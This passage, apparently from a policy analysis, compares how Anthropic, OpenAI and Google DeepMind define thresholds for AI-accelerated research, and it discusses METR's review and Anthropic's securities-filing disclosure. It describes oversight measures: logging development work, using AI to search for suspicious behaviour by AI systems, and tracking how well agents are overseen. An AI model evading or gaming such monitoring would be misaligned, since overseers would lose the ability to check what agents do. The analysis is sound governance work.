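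The policy uses two baselines. One is the pace Anthropic would expect now without significant help from AI, and the other is the fastest pace it has sustained without that help. The two can produce different results. Suppose two companies each once managed 15 index points a year without AI.

| | Pace now | Pace now without AI | Compared with no AI | Compared with the old record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
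| Ideas have become harder to find | 27 | 12 | 2.25 | 1.8 |
| The company has bought far more compute | 32 | 20 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

If the doubling has to hold against both baselines, neither company meets the threshold. A company can't meet it merely because its unaided research would have slowed down, since its pace must also be double the old record, and it can't meet it by buying chips, since the comparison with no AI excludes their effect.

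### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's definitions

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

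Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also has two levels. AI reaches the first when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Companies revise these policies often, as Anthropic did in July, so the 2025 wording may no longer apply.

| Threshold | What it measures | Baseline | Must AI be the cause? | Warning before a large speedup |
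|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help to each researcher | Researchers in 2024 | Yes | Most |
| Anthropic, pace | Overall progress, 2 times as fast | No AI, and the fastest pace without AI | Plausibly, for a substantial part | Some, because expectations count |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Overall progress, substantially faster | Historical pace | Yes | Little, because it has already happened |
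| OpenAI, Critical (pace) | New generation of models, 5 times as fast | Pace in 2024 | Yes | Least |

A company might have a labour uplift of 4 and make overall progress 1.6 times as fast as it would without AI. These figures are consistent with Cotra's square-root rule, which gives an overall multiplier of about 1.7 for an uplift of 4. They also resemble Anthropic's situation in spring 2026 if its staff were right about their own uplift, though Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that they were.

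This company, with an uplift of 4, has probably passed OpenAI's High level, since an assistant that adds roughly one engineer's work to each researcher's own gives an uplift of about 2. It is far from the Critical level on pace, because a fivefold overall pace would require an uplift of about 50. Whether it has reached Google DeepMind's acceleration level depends on whether an overall pace of 1.6 times counts as substantial. None of the levels that require AI to replace researchers applies, because an uplift of 4 is possible while people still make every important decision.

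Under Anthropic's policy, whether the company has met the threshold depends on what its managers expect. Its observed pace is too low, but by the same rule, an uplift of about 6 would double its overall pace. If uplift doubles every six months, the company will reach that level in about four months. If its managers believe that forecast and the other two conditions hold, they should declare the threshold met now. If they instead expect uplift to level off at 5, they should not declare it met.

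### Has Anthropic crossed its line?

Anthropic's position changed twice in about three months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. On November 2, the company wrote in papers for its planned public share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 10, stated, as Zinner reports, that the company had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

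A day earlier, Anthropic had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

Cotra had concluded on November 6 that Anthropic was already past the threshold, based on METR's finding that the company's pace had roughly doubled. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted report. Anthropic and Cotra now agree that the threshold is met, but Cotra thinks past progress is enough to meet it, while Anthropic relies partly on future progress.

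Part of this disagreement may come from the baseline. Anthropic was fairly confident in August that its speedup in 2025 had causes other than AI, and that AI had become a key factor only in keeping the faster trend going. If so, the company had already improved at about its present pace for some months without much help from AI. If those months count as its fastest sustained pace without AI, its present pace is far less than double the baseline. Cotra's reading holds only if those months were too short a period to count. That is reasonable for a few months at the end of 2025, but "sustained" could be interpreted differently.

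METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and Tadepalli's argument about experiment compute lowers that to 44%. The dispute matters less here because either share could count as a substantial part.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers an earlier date, July 15. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had then posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also thought the public version of the report understated the acceleration, given the 1.97 it had calculated from the private version. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by that date.

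METR treats the threshold as an early warning, so a company can cross it while the risk of catastrophe is low. Crossing it doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop developing models. According to Zinner, the company plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans more security research and systematic tests of whether its models are aligned. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

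### The delay in measuring a speedup

If Anthropic crossed the threshold by July 15, it took almost four months to say so. At twice the old pace, that is enough time for progress that would previously have taken nearly eight months.

Some delay is unavoidable when the threshold is an observed pace. Suppose a company's models gain 15 index points a year, and the pace suddenly doubles. After two months, its models are only 2.5 points above the old trend. If a single model often scores 3 points above or below the trend by chance, the gap is hard to dismiss only once it reaches about 6 points, which takes about five months. By then, the company has made as much progress as it used to make in ten months. The real delay is longer, because the research behind a model happens months before anyone can test it.

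In its first share-sale filing, on October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened to it.

The uncertainty in METR's estimate comes largely from the choice of models and baseline, so more precise measurement wouldn't help much. METR would not be surprised by a true factor of 1.3 or 3, so its estimate can't establish whether Anthropic's speedup is above or below 2. A company that waits for strong evidence will act late. Acting on a central estimate will sometimes mean acting unnecessarily, but for an early warning that is usually the less harmful error, since better record-keeping and security are useful even if the pace has risen by only half.

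Anthropic's policy counts expected progress, which is a sensible way to reduce the delay, but outsiders can't check the forecasts. Anthropic did not state which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR saw forecasts but could not publish them. A company could also put off a declaration by forecasting a slowdown that outsiders can't check.

### Evidence that only the company holds

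Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most of what the public knows about AI and its risks comes from AI companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves. METR's assessment is an exception, but the redactions limit what the public can learn from it. Anthropic's reason for the redactions, that the information could help other developers, is serious because the details that would best show whether AI is accelerating research may also show a competitor how to speed up its own.

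The terms of METR's reviews of Anthropic have improved. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, Anthropic could have blocked the whole review from being published, although it made no redactions. By November, Anthropic could only remove information, and METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether it mattered to METR's findings.

The public learned of Anthropic's determination through a securities filing. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A company that sells shares has to tell investors about major risks, and that duty may have led to more disclosure here than the safety policy did. A privately held company with the same speedup would have no such duty to investors at large.

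### Proposed remedies

One proposal is to watch several measures at once. Kaplan argues that a complete system for pacing AI development would have to make up for the weaknesses of pretraining loss, and wants to work with other companies on shared measures. Anthropic has proposed three for public reporting: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute.

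These measures don't track the speedup directly, but a rising share of AI-led research could give a warning before finished models improve faster, and compute records could show whether larger experiments explain the change. The oversight measure covers a risk that a threshold on pace misses, because the same speedup is more dangerous if nobody is checking what the agents do. METR had earlier suggested two other leading indicators, algorithmic efficiency over time and spending on each research input.

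A company that uses several measures will sometimes find that they disagree. Suppose AI's share of research work doubles in six months while algorithms improve at the same rate as before. That could mean the speedup will soon appear in the models, or that AI has taken over work that was never holding research back. If the company hasn't decided beforehand how to treat such a case, it can choose whichever measure gives the result it wants.

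Anthropic also plans to bring in outside evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor the three measures. Evaluators who stay at the company could notice a change sooner than a team that visits for eleven weeks, but the public would benefit less from their work if the company could still redact their main evidence. The company could agree with the evaluators in advance never to redact a few results, such as a range for the overall multiplier and their opinion on whether the threshold is met.

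All of this is voluntary. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish information about trends in automated AI research. They also want Congress to require incident reporting, whistleblower protections, and transparency about how companies manage the risks of that research. They argue that open letters and companies' private studies are not enough to judge the danger. Mowshowitz goes further and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers see the full report.

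Fist and colleagues also propose a different response to a crossed threshold. They would set thresholds for the research activities that pose severe risks. A company that exceeded one would have incentives to move staff and compute from that activity into safety research or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. They stress that progress under this system could still be much faster than today.

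A reporting rule would be of little use if companies only had to say whether they had crossed their own thresholds. The company with an uplift of 4 would answer yes under OpenAI's High level but could answer no under Anthropic's policy, even though its research would be the same in both cases. To compare companies, a regulator would need each one's estimates of labour uplift and overall pace, and the baseline and method behind them.
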